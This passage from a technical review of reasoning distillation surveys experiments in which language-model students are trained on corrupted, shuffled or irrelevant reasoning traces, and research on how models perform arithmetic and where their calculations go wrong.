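If fine-tuning brings out existing ability, it should do little for a model with little ability. The results for other base models roughly fit this. Yang and colleagues trained them on the same ten solutions and averaged their scores on six tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 24.1 to 46.9 percent, but DeepSeek-Math-7B rose only from 9.9 to 10.2 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 3.7 to 3.9. Llama-3.1-8B went from 3.6 to 11.2. The much stronger Qwen2.5-Math-72B stayed at 59.2, perhaps because it already answered in the expected way.

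The weak models may have had more ability than these figures suggest. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, measured Llama-3.1-8B at 39 percent on GSM8K with four worked examples in the prompt. In the ten-solution experiment, it scored 5.5 percent before training and 17.3 percent after, less than half of what it scored with the prompt. DeepSeek-Math-7B had the same scores before and after training on four of the six tests, so the training may hardly have changed its behavior. Its instruction-trained version averaged 37.8. The missing gains could mean that these models lacked the ability, or just that ten examples were too few to bring it out.

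### Imitating R1's style with an ordinary model

Instead of damaging good traces, Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, had a model without special training in reasoning imitate the style of one that had it. They first analyzed about 17,000 successful traces by DeepSeek-R1 and identified four stages: framing the problem, exploring approaches, verifying results and putting the solution together. They also sorted the phrases that mark a change of direction, which they call pivots, into four kinds:

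- realization, such as "Wait"
- verification, such as "Let me double-check"
- exploration, such as "What if"
- integration, such as "Now I see how"

The pivots were identified by matching word patterns. Integration phrases were by far the most common, at about 68 per trace, but that category includes "Therefore", which appears in almost any worked solution. Verification phrases appeared only 1.4 times per trace.

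Lippmann and Yang then described the stages and pivots in a prompt and had GPT-4o solve problems in that style. They gave it up to five attempts at each problem and kept only traces with correct answers. This produced 18,242 traces averaging about 2,100 tokens, and they took the same number of real R1 traces, averaging about 2,500 tokens. They trained three students on each set. The students were already instruction-tuned, so the researchers were less likely to mistake a failure to answer for a failure to reason. Each cell below gives the score on MATH-500, then on the 2024 AIME.

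| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 / 6.7 | 52.8 / 10.0 | 76.8 / 16.7 |
| Questions and answers, no traces | 40.6 / 6.7 | 56.2 / 13.3 | 78.8 / 20.0 |
| GPT-4o traces with wrong answers | 48.2 / 10.0 | 62.8 / 20.0 | 80.2 / 26.7 |
| GPT-4o traces | 64.2 / 16.7 | 77.0 / 33.3 | 83.4 / 46.7 |
| Real R1 traces | 68.4 / 23.3 | 78.2 / 33.3 | 89.0 / 53.3 |

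On MATH-500, the two smaller students trained on imitation traces achieved 87 and 95 percent of the gain from training on real traces, and the largest student achieved 54 percent. Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies heavily on stylistic patterns.

The best support for that conclusion would be a comparison with a student trained on GPT-4o's ordinary step-by-step solutions, without the stages and pivots, but the researchers did not train one. GPT-4o's traces ended in right answers and presumably contained mostly sound mathematics, so the students could have learned from the content, the style or both. The prompt also changed more than the wording of the traces. With its instructions to test intermediate results and reconsider assumptions, GPT-4o's own score on MATH-500 rose from 75.4 to 81.2 percent.

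The AIME scores are better evidence that training brought out ability the students already had. GPT-4o solved five of the 30 problems with the same prompt. After training on GPT-4o's traces, Ministral 8B solved ten and Qwen2.5 32B solved 14. The students cannot have copied solutions to such problems from a teacher that fails at most of them. They wrote much longer responses after training, and the extra length may have let them use knowledge they could not apply in a short answer. With only 30 problems, though, each one changes the score by more than three percentage points.

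In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) notably improved a base model's reasoning with fewer than 920 examples. After training, the model used many more logical connectors and phrases that sound like a person thinking. They interpret this as more flexible reasoning, in which the model tries several approaches and monitors its own progress. This explanation lies between a change in style and new mathematics, but word counts can't distinguish a model that really reconsiders its approach from one that has only picked up the phrases for it. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), reports that the base model's score also changed significantly with the prompt.

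### Wrong answers at the end of right steps

A trace with a wrong final answer can still contain correct reasoning. To make their wrong-answer variant, Lippmann and Yang had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, invent an incorrect answer in the same form as the right one, such as 9.11 for 9.9. They left the preceding reasoning unchanged and state that it remains correct up to the answer. They also say they are not claiming that style alone improves reasoning.

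That small change cut Llama's score on MATH-500 from 64.2 to 48.2 percent, erasing more than half of its gain. One plausible reason is that all 18,242 examples showed a sound derivation followed by an answer that contradicted it, so the students may have learned to give answers that don't follow from their derivations. In that case, the variant's score understates what they learned from the steps.

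Chandra and colleagues used wrong answers that arose naturally. They had Google's Gemma-2-27B attempt each training problem 64 times, then built one set of traces with right answers and another with wrong ones. They compared both sets with the correct solutions that people had written for the datasets. The figures below are each student's best accuracy during training, in percent. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and the dataset has no human solutions.

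| Student and test | Untrained, four worked examples in the prompt | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH-500 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |

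On GSM8K, models trained on wrong-answer traces scored 11 and 20 points higher than those trained on human solutions. They also scored 15 and 20 points higher than the untrained model with worked examples in its prompt, so a bad prompt is a less likely explanation here than for the ten-solution experiment. Their slight lead over models trained on right-answer traces may have more to do with the choice of problems. The teacher produced wrong answers to only 594 of the problems, presumably harder ones on average, and the researchers drew the right-answer traces at random from the rest of the data.

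The evidence on MATH-500 is weaker. Choosing the best result during training favors erratic runs. When Chandra and colleagues averaged over all of training instead, Llama scored 15 percent with wrong-answer traces and 17 percent with human solutions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already scored 53 percent before this training, gained nothing from wrong-answer traces. On Countdown, where a solution needs an exact sequence of operations, traces with right answers helped about twice as much as traces with wrong ones.

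Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations for the results. One is that model-written text is easier for the student to learn from because it is closer to what the student would write itself. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong-answer traces. To test this explanation, they had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's best score on MATH-500 from 17 to 20 percent and the larger Gemma-2-9B's from 30 to 37, which was better than with any other set. Wording therefore matters even when the mathematics stays the same. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the student than the originals, so something else about them, such as more explicit explanation, may have helped.

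Their other explanation is that wrong-answer traces contain many right steps. In one problem, a woman divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags and half of one bag spills. The trace correctly gives 6 kilos per bag, 3 kilos lost and 3 left in the torn bag. But the last step uses 3 kilos instead of 6 for each of the three intact bags, so the final answer is 12 kilos instead of 21. The researchers read ten wrong-answer traces from each of two teachers and found only minor problems in 13 of the 20. They also read 20 right-answer traces and found the reasoning wrong in six. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the two kinds of training set differ much less in their steps than in their answers.

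The researchers then removed the correct steps as well. They asked the teacher for completely flawed solutions, and it wrote solutions with invented formulas. In a problem about how many lemons make four gallons of lemonade, it multiplied the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24 without justification. The researchers then trained Gemma-2-2B on mixtures of these solutions and traces that reached the right answer.

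| Share of completely flawed traces | Best accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 23 |
| 25 percent | 18 |
| 50 percent | 14 |
| 75 percent | 12 |
| 100 percent | 8 |

The flawed traces looked like solutions, and at the start they were about as easy for the student to predict as the right-answer traces. After training on the flawed traces alone, the student scored 8 percent. Before training, it scored 12 percent with a plain prompt and 17 percent with worked examples. If the student learned only layout, the bottom row should have been close to the top one. The test is somewhat harsh because invented formulas do more harm than missing content would, but it comes closer than the others to testing a familiar layout without sound mathematics.

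### Traces that have nothing to do with the problem

The rival reading doesn't apply when a model starts with no ability. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from random weights to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The trace for each maze was the record of a standard search algorithm, A*, listing every cell the algorithm considers and its estimated cost. A program can check each line of the record. The researchers then swapped traces between mazes, so that each example contained a maze and its correct path but the search record of a different maze.

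On one type of maze, models trained on paths alone solved 10.0 percent, models trained with matching traces solved 79.9 percent, and models trained with exchanged traces solved 83.3 percent. On an unfamiliar type of maze, a second pair of models solved 95.4 percent when trained with exchanged traces and 62.1 percent when trained with matching ones. The models trained with exchanged traces never wrote a valid trace. At some proportions, mixing the two kinds gave worse results than using either alone, which led Valmeekam and colleagues to suggest that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

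The researchers conclude that the models trained on matching traces also picked up the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. On mazes that needed slightly longer searches than those in training, the models found a correct path 35.0 percent of the time, and about 62 percent of those paths followed a valid trace. On mazes that needed even longer searches, the figures fell to 16.2 and 52 percent.

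Since the traces were irrelevant and the models had no prior ability, neither sound steps nor hidden knowledge can explain the gain. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra tokens work like an addition to the prompt and can make a correct solution more likely even if they are meaningless. The finding may not carry over to mathematics, because the answer to a maze is a whole path, which shows the student every correct move even when the trace is useless. In mathematics the answer is often a single number, so the student sees the calculations only in the trace.

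*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports a similar experiment with pretrained students and questions about short texts. Each trace named the type of question and the relevant fact. In the incorrect traces both were wrong, but the final answer was always right. The results varied with the dataset. On questions about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9 percent after training on incorrect traces, 52.9 on correct ones and 60.3 without traces. On questions from a search engine, it scored 26.3 percent with correct traces and 20.3 with incorrect ones, both far above its score without traces. A larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, scored slightly lower with incorrect traces than with correct ones on the questions about time.

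In four of the six combinations of small student and dataset, training without traces worked better than training with correct ones, so the students often didn't need the trace to find the answer. When that is so, an error in the trace does little harm. Bhambri and colleagues limit their findings to this kind of question answering, and note that for many mathematics problems nobody has a general procedure for producing steps that a program can check.

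## What happens when the order of steps is broken

Most of the experiments described so far damaged the content of a trace and kept its steps in order. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged either the content or the order of the same long traces. They concluded that students depend much more on the order. (This is not the group that compared DeepSeek's traces with those of gpt-oss.)

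### One student, eighteen training sets

The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the same developer. The researchers collected 4,618 of the teacher's mathematics traces that reached correct answers. Each trace had a long section of thoughts followed by a tidy worked solution.

The content changes kept the steps in their original order. One training set contained traces with wrong final answers. Others had some digits replaced with random ones, or had sentences containing phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" removed.

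To disrupt the order, the researchers used another model to split the reasoning in each trace into steps at points of backtracking, checking or other breaks. A step could contain several lines of connected algebra, which stayed together. The researchers then shuffled a third, two-thirds or all of the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems, leaving the worked solution at the end intact.

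The table shows the most extreme version of each change, plus the set with 70 percent of digits replaced. The average also includes the 2023 AMC, another school contest.

| Training set | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | 2024 AIME | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 47.6 | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 89.2 | 58.5 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers | 88.6 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
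| Check and "wait" sentences removed | 86.6 | 54.4 | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 70 percent of digits random | 85.6 | 54.8 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 5.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 49.1 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 45.4 | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps from other problems | 77.0 | 41.1 | 10.0 | 44.5 |

Training on shuffled steps raised the student's average score by about 2 points, compared with 12 for training on correct traces. These gains are measured from 54.2, the average of the untrained student's four scores. The paper also uses this figure, but its table gives the average as 56.7, which would put the untrained student slightly above the one trained on shuffled steps.

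The smaller gaps mean little. The 3.3-point loss that Li and colleagues report on the AIME after randomizing half the digits is one problem out of 30. They also trained each student only once. Removing half of the sentences with checking phrases gave a higher average (65.9) than removing a fifth (62.3), so a difference of three or four points could be chance. Shuffling had a larger and more regular effect. The average fell to 62.3, 57.2 and 56.1 as the share of shuffled steps rose, and the fully shuffled student did worse than the correctly trained one on all four tests.

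Damaging the content did reduce the gains on some tests. When 70 percent of the digits were random, the student kept about two-thirds of the gain on OlympiadBench but less than a fifth of the small gain on MATH-500. The conference version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), is more cautious. It drops the subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!" and warns that the conclusions may not hold for training at DeepSeek's scale.

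### What the damaged students wrote

These students reproduced the surface template of reasoning without the dependencies between steps. More than 92 percent of responses from the student trained on shuffled steps opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The responses also referred to calculations and cases they had never introduced. The student trained on steps from other problems wrote a "Case 2" with no "Case 1" and proposed a different approach without trying a first one, although its individual steps were usually coherent.

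The 92 percent probably matches the training data. The researchers cut the traces where the teacher turned back or checked itself, so most steps after the first would open with a phrase that signals one of these moves. If a typical trace had twelve or thirteen steps, a random order would put a step other than the original first one at the start about 92 percent of the time. The student had learned to begin as its training texts did, with phrases that make no sense at the start of a solution.

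Response length and the number of such phrases also came apart from accuracy.

| Training set | Tokens per response, MATH-500 | Tokens per response, AIME | Checking and backtracking phrases per response, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 684 | 825 | 0 |
| Correct traces | 3,551 | 13,088 | 143 |
| All steps shuffled | 5,613 | 18,054 | 210 |
| All steps from other problems | 5,383 | 5,304 | 44 |
| Two-thirds of steps deleted | 2,078 | 6,798 | 90 |
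| All steps deleted | 482 | 620 | 0 |

The student trained on shuffled steps wrote more than the one trained on steps in the correct order and used more of these phrases, yet solved fewer problems. The student trained on steps from other problems wrote about 5,300 tokens whether the test was easy or hard. The reasoning it trained on was unrelated to the question, so it could not have learned from the length of that reasoning to write more on harder problems.

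Li and colleagues report that deleting two-thirds of the steps raised the use of these phrases 45-fold over the untrained student, without a matching improvement in accuracy. The 45-fold figure does not follow from their tables, because the untrained student used almost none of the phrases, which makes any ratio nearly arbitrary. There is still a clear contrast between the phrasing and the accuracy of the student trained on the shortened traces. It used 20 to 90 of the phrases per response, depending on the test, but averaged 53.5 percent, slightly below the untrained student.

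These students learned from deliberately broken traces, so their behavior shows that a student can learn the template without learning how the steps depend on each other, but not how often this happens after training on intact traces, where a "wait" may introduce a real check.

### Why random digits did so little harm

The average was still 62.0 with 70 percent of the digits randomized, but fell to 2.7 when all of them were random. Li and colleagues do not explain the sudden drop, but a likely reason is that the correct digit remained the most common one until every digit was randomized.

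Suppose each digit is one token and the researchers replace a share *r* of the digits with a random digit from 0 to 9. A replacement matches the original one time in ten, so

$$P(\text{original digit}) = (1-r) + \frac{r}{10}, \qquad P(\text{any other particular digit}) = \frac{r}{10}$$

At *r* = 0.7, the original digit appears 37 percent of the time and each of the other nine appears 7 percent of the time. The loss still favors the original because the errors are split evenly among nine digits. At *r* = 1, every digit appears 10 percent of the time, so the student can only guess.

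This explanation must be incomplete, because a student that reproduced those frequencies and sampled from them would get most digits wrong. Either the student usually picked its most probable digit, or it never fully adopted the corrupted frequencies. The second is plausible because the student could already do arithmetic and, at 96 examples per update, one pass through the data changed its weights only about 48 times. The final drop also suggests that the randomizing changed the answers in the closing solutions. The paper says the solutions stayed intact, but only in its description of the changes to steps.

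Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, found a similar threshold in a much simpler setting. They trained a model with 410 million weights on written-out additions of numbers with up to ten digits. It learned to add perfectly when 70 percent of the digits in every trace were corrupted, but learned nothing at 90 percent. If corruption always replaced a digit with a different one, 90 percent is the rate at which the right digit stops being more common than any other. Their explanation is that the model can draw on several earlier steps when it predicts a number, so one bad step matters less.

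That explanation implies that an error should do more damage if later steps build on it, and Havrilla and Iyer found that it did. When they corrupted a number during the calculation, so that everything after it was wrong too, the model did worse even at lower rates of corruption.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested errors of this second kind on word problems. They sorted a small model's mistakes into six types, such as multiplying instead of dividing. A program then put one mistake into each GSM8K solution and recalculated what followed. Some training sets paired wrong steps with the right answer, or right steps with a wrong answer. After training on correct solutions, their student, OLMo-2-1B, solved 43.6 percent of problems in at least one of two attempts. When every solution was corrupted, its average score across all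 the training sets was 13.8 percent, and its lowest was almost zero.

Students can learn a wrong method from a thousand solutions that all multiply where they should divide, but random digits contain no consistent mistake to learn. The results are only loosely comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because OLMo-2-1B started with much less ability than their model. Further training by reinforcement learning reversed the damage. Students then averaged about 60 percent at every level of corruption, as did the student first trained on correct solutions.

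### Reading a trace and writing one

Order matters much less when a model only has to read a finished trace. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained no models. They gave large models their own completed traces with the lines shuffled and had them answer immediately. On the 2025 AIME, gpt-oss-120b scored 91.3 percent with the original traces and 90.9 percent with the shuffled ones. Masking every digit in mathematical traces reduced accuracy to zero. A finished trace usually contains the answer, or the numbers needed to work it out, and a model can find those whatever order the lines are in.

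A model writing a trace has only the question and the tokens it has already written to work from. In the tennis-ball problem, shuffling could put "5 + 6 = 11" before the sentence that works out the 6. Training on that order teaches the student to write the sum before the calculation it depends on. The student might manage this for tennis balls by working out the 6 internally, but not for the twentieth step of a competition problem. There it learns to write a result it cannot yet compute, which would explain the references to missing calculations.

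*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a way to stop other developers from training students on a model's traces. The method moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the reasoning that supports it. People can still follow the text, and may even find it easier, but a student that imitates it has to give each conclusion before working it out.

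The deletion results are harder to interpret because deletion also shortens the trace. When Li and colleagues deleted every step, only the closing solution remained, so the student went back to short answers. Its score of 49.5 is better evidence about the value of long thoughts than about their order.

Partial deletion can be worse than removing the trace completely. In Havrilla and Iyer's addition task, deleting 75 percent of the lines from every example cut accuracy to about 60 percent, while deleting all of them left it at 91. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for students that learn to operate websites. Its student completed 41.5 percent of tasks after training with full reasoning, 33.6 percent with none, and 26.8 percent with each block of reasoning cut off at 250 characters. Li and colleagues' student was an exception,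 averaging 53.5 with two-thirds of the steps deleted and 49.5 with all of them deleted. A broken trace may have been worse than none in the addition and web tasks because simple additions and many web actions can be done without written reasoning.

It also matters which steps are removed. *EPiC* (2025) keeps the beginning of a trace, where the model works out what the problem asks, and the end, where it settles on a solution. It drops steps from the exploratory middle and reports performance comparable to training on full traces. Removing individual tokens worked worse than removing whole steps at random. Later steps may depend little on a dead end in the middle, so a student can follow the reasoning without it.

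### Why disrupted steps seemed to help in the ten-solution experiment

In the ten-solution experiment by Yang, Huang and colleagues, training on solutions with disrupted steps raised the student's average by almost 15 points. Li and colleagues found a gain of 2 points from shuffled steps, but their set-up differed in almost every respect.

| | Ten-solution experiment | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
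| Student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Traces | ordinary step-by-step solutions | long thoughts with backtracking, then an intact solution |
| Training examples | 10, repeated 20 times | 4,618 |
| MATH-500, untrained | 54.2 | 84.8 |
| MATH-500, correct traces | 81.2 | 89.2 |
| MATH-500, disrupted or shuffled steps | 69.8 | 81.8 |

The base model's starting score understated its ability, which explains most of the disagreement. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got stuck repeating itself at the end of about 20 percent of its MATH-500 responses, which can prevent it from giving a final answer. Training on ten solutions could correct this repetition even if their steps were out of order. Li and colleagues' student had already learned to follow instructions and finish its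 answers, so training had far fewer such failures to correct.

Compared with a well-prompted base model, students trained on traces with disrupted steps gained almost nothing on MATH-500, and the larger student scored 3 points lower after training on shuffled steps.

The length of the traces and the amount of training probably widened the gap. In a short solution, the student can work out many of the steps directly from the question, so it loses less when the steps are reordered, whereas long traces constantly refer back to their own earlier attempts. Ten examples are also too few to thoroughly teach a new way of writing, while 4,618 out-of-order traces were enough to make almost every response start in the middle. Yang and colleagues left out the AIME and AMC because they have so few problems, but Li and colleagues' students made a good part of their gains on those two tests.

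### Later work on order and shape

The result for wrong answers has held up in larger experiments. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each, then trained students from three model families on either the 22,222 correct attempts or the 25,778 wrong ones. On five mathematics tests, with 16 responses per problem, students trained on wrong attempts gained 94.7 percent as much as those trained on correct ones. They also improved on the problems whose wrong solutions they had studied. Qwen3-4B-Base rose by 21.5 points to 34.6 percent on those problems, compared with 36.4 percent when trained on correct attempts, so it had not simply memorized the wrong answers. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* concludes that students mainly learn how to organize knowledge they already have. The experiments did not shuffle any steps, and the wrong attempts may still have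 contained many sound ones.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested disordered and irrelevant traces on problems where a program can check every step. The study trained small models from random weights on artificial word problems with up to 15 operations. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, and a model that always answered zero would score about 15 percent.

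| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10 percent scrambled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30 percent scrambled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped with another problem's | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

Light scrambling did not make the answers less accurate, although none of that model's own traces passed the check. Heavier scrambling reduced accuracy most on long problems. The model trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 30 percent of those with eleven. This may explain why irrelevant traces were harmless in the maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, whose group overlaps with this one, but harmful to Li and colleagues' student. Hard competition problems can seldom be solved without a usable trace.

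In *The Molecular Structure of Thought*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to describe the structure of a good trace directly. They labeled each move between steps as deeper reasoning, reflection or exploration, and counted how often each kind followed another. The resulting patterns had correlations above 0.9 across strong reasoning models. Like Li and colleagues, they found that with enough training, students did about as well without words such as "wait", as long as the traces still contained the behavior those words signal. Mixing traces from two strong teachers made training less stable and lowered performance.

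But these patterns cannot account for much of the difference between good and bad training data. The patterns in DeepSeek-R1's and gpt-oss's traces had a correlation of up to 0.95, yet the base version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 19.5 percent on six tests after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 33.7 percent after training on gpt-oss's. The labels also record only the type of each step, not whether it uses the earlier result correctly, so a trace could keep the same pattern even if every number in it were wrong.

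*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* comes closer to measuring step dependencies. It converts traces of logic puzzles into graphs that link each claim to the claims it depends on, and finds that models with the same accuracy can have very different graphs. But it examines the traces of existing reasoning models and does not train students on traces with different graphs.

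## Arithmetic errors inside well-formed steps

A trace can have every step in the right order and still go wrong inside a single line. Suppose a shop has 24 boxes of 36 pencils, and 17 of the pencils are broken. How many can it sell? The correct working is 24 × 36 = 864, then 864 − 17 = 847. Now imagine a student that writes:

> Step 1: Find the total number of pencils. 24 × 36 = 844
>
> Step 2: Subtract the broken pencils. 844 − 17 = 827
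>
> Answer: 827

The student got one digit wrong in one product. Its plan and layout are correct, and the subtraction in Step 2 is correct for the number it starts from.

### How a language model gets the result

After writing "24 × 36 =", a language model has to produce each token of the answer in one pass through its layers, unless it writes out intermediate results or uses a tool.

Writing the answer from left to right makes this harder, because carries in long multiplication move from right to left. Qwen models write one digit per token, so when they multiply 24 × 36, they must write the 8 in 864 before they have written anything about the columns whose carries affect it. A person who gets 844 may have made a mistake in a partial product, taking 24 × 6 to be 124 instead of 144. The hypothetical student model wrote no partial products, so its error probably arose differently.

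In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of such answers in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They replaced the internal values of one component at a time with values from a different problem and measured how the probability of the right answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's behavior on any one of the four basic operations.

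Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each contributes a little, and together they give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When Llama3-8B got an answer wrong, it still had relevant neurons, but on average their total support for the right number was slightly lower.

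The models in that study represent most numbers as single tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues note that models that tokenize each digit separately may work differently. But *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for different digit positions, so a model may process digits separately internally.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum along one path, working out its last digit along another, and combining the two. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. A model can therefore learn to explain a standard procedure without using it to get the answer, and a student trained on a teacher's explanations could easily do the same.

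Multiplication errors also suggest that models can get some properties of a number right and others wrong. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 products to complete directly after the equals sign. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4 percent of them right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1 percent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent by chance. Writing 844 for 864 fits this pattern, since 4 and 6 are both even and the result is off by 2.3 percent. Readers can easily miss errors like this. However, the odd-even pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, which got fewer than 30 percent of the products right.

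Putting a calculation inside a tidy solution does not seem to give the model a better mechanism for doing it. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, the same calculations as plain arithmetic, word problems and Python code. The same small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but not in another, copying those neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions. The copied activity came from a run with the same numbers and may have carried the answer, so this result doesn't show that the model had almost solved the failed version.

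A model can avoid predicting the answer to 24 × 36 in one step by writing out the procedure: 24 × 30 = 720, 24 × 6 = 144, 720 + 144 = 864. It still predicts each result, but each is easier to predict than the full product, and later steps can use the results already written. With a tool, the model writes only the expression, and a program evaluates it and inserts the result.

Even large models benefit from tools when the numbers are long. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models from 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give just the answer. Most errors came from misaligning the digits or mishandling a carry where a column added up to 9 or 10. Each of these borderline carries seemed to fail independently with probability *p*, so a sum with *n* of them would come out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run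 code. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

### Ways for a tidy step to be wrong

A well-formed step can contain errors other than a wrong product. A student model can get the pencil problem wrong in at least five ways.

| Error | What the student writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| False product or sum | 24 × 36 = 844, then 844 − 17 = 827 | 827 |
| Wrong number carried over from an earlier line | 24 × 36 = 864, then 846 − 17 = 829 | 829 |
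| Miscounted item (if the question lists the boxes one by one) | 23 × 36 = 828, then 828 − 17 = 811 | 811 |
| Operation that does not fit the problem | 24 × 36 = 864, then 864 + 17 = 881 | 881 |
| Skipped step | 24 × 36 = 864, so the shop can sell 864 | 864 |

A calculator would prevent only the false product. It would return 829 for 846 − 17 and 881 for 864 + 17, which are correct results for the wrong calculations. *Masked Thought* (2024) classifies errors by this difference, defining a calculator error as one that an external calculator could fix, making the whole trace correct. A single missing step also counts as minor, because one added line repairs the solution. Fixing a misunderstood question, or steps that don't follow from earlier ones, takes much more rewriting.

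Error categories are harder to apply when the trace doesn't show where a number came from, as in the charger example from Dai and colleagues. Longer traces also need more categories. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) includes categories for mistakes in handling variables and for "reflection errors", where a model doesn't examine its own solution enough.

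### What students get wrong after SFT

Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, separated calculation errors from planning errors in the number puzzle Countdown. For a model trained by SFT on worked traces, they checked all of the reasoning for calculation errors but only the final expression for planning errors, and a response could contain both.

Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, but planning errors became much more common with four. This makes sense because adding a number expands the search far more than it complicates each calculation. With the four basic operations, three numbers can form 192 expressions and four can form 7,680, counting equivalent expressions separately.

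Xu and Wang then trained a version that could call a calculator. On 1,024 new puzzles, the share solved on a single attempt rose from 26.4 to 35.8 percent. The calculator may not account for the whole gain, because the new training data differed in other ways. When an original trace contained a wrong calculation, Xu and Wang corrected it and replaced the rest of the trace, using a continuation that reached the right answer when they had one. The new model called the calculator less than once per response on average, so it was still predicting most of its intermediate results.

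One of the printed failures contains a calculation error that did not cause the wrong answer. The task was to make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48, which (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) does. The model had been trained with SFT and reinforcement learning, and had no calculator. It wrote −5 + 11 = −4 in one attempt and −5 + 11 = 6 in later ones. Correcting the −4 would not have helped, because that attempt used all four numbers and ended far from 44. The model failed because it never tried 99 − 11. It finally submitted an expression it had already calculated as 86. Counting calculation errors anywhere in the trace therefore overstates how often they cause wrong answers.

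Calculation errors were also the most common type of error made by a small student distilled on word problems. *Key-Point-Driven Mathematical Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Model* (2024) used ChatGPT as the teacher and FlanT5-base, a Google model with 250 million weights, as the student. In a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, the student's failures included 45 calculation errors, 36 misunderstandings of the question and 11 missing steps.

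Another version of the student learned to write Python programs, which an interpreter then ran. It scored 20.09 percent on GSM8K, compared with 7.05 percent for the student that wrote its steps in words. If arithmetic errors had been the only fault in those 45 solutions, removing them should have raised accuracy to about 50 percent. Probably many of the solutions had other faults, or the student made new mistakes in its programs. On three other sets of word problems, which generally need fewer steps, programs raised accuracy by about 30 points. Magister and colleagues' calculator raised GSM8K accuracy by 16 points, close to the 13-point gain here.

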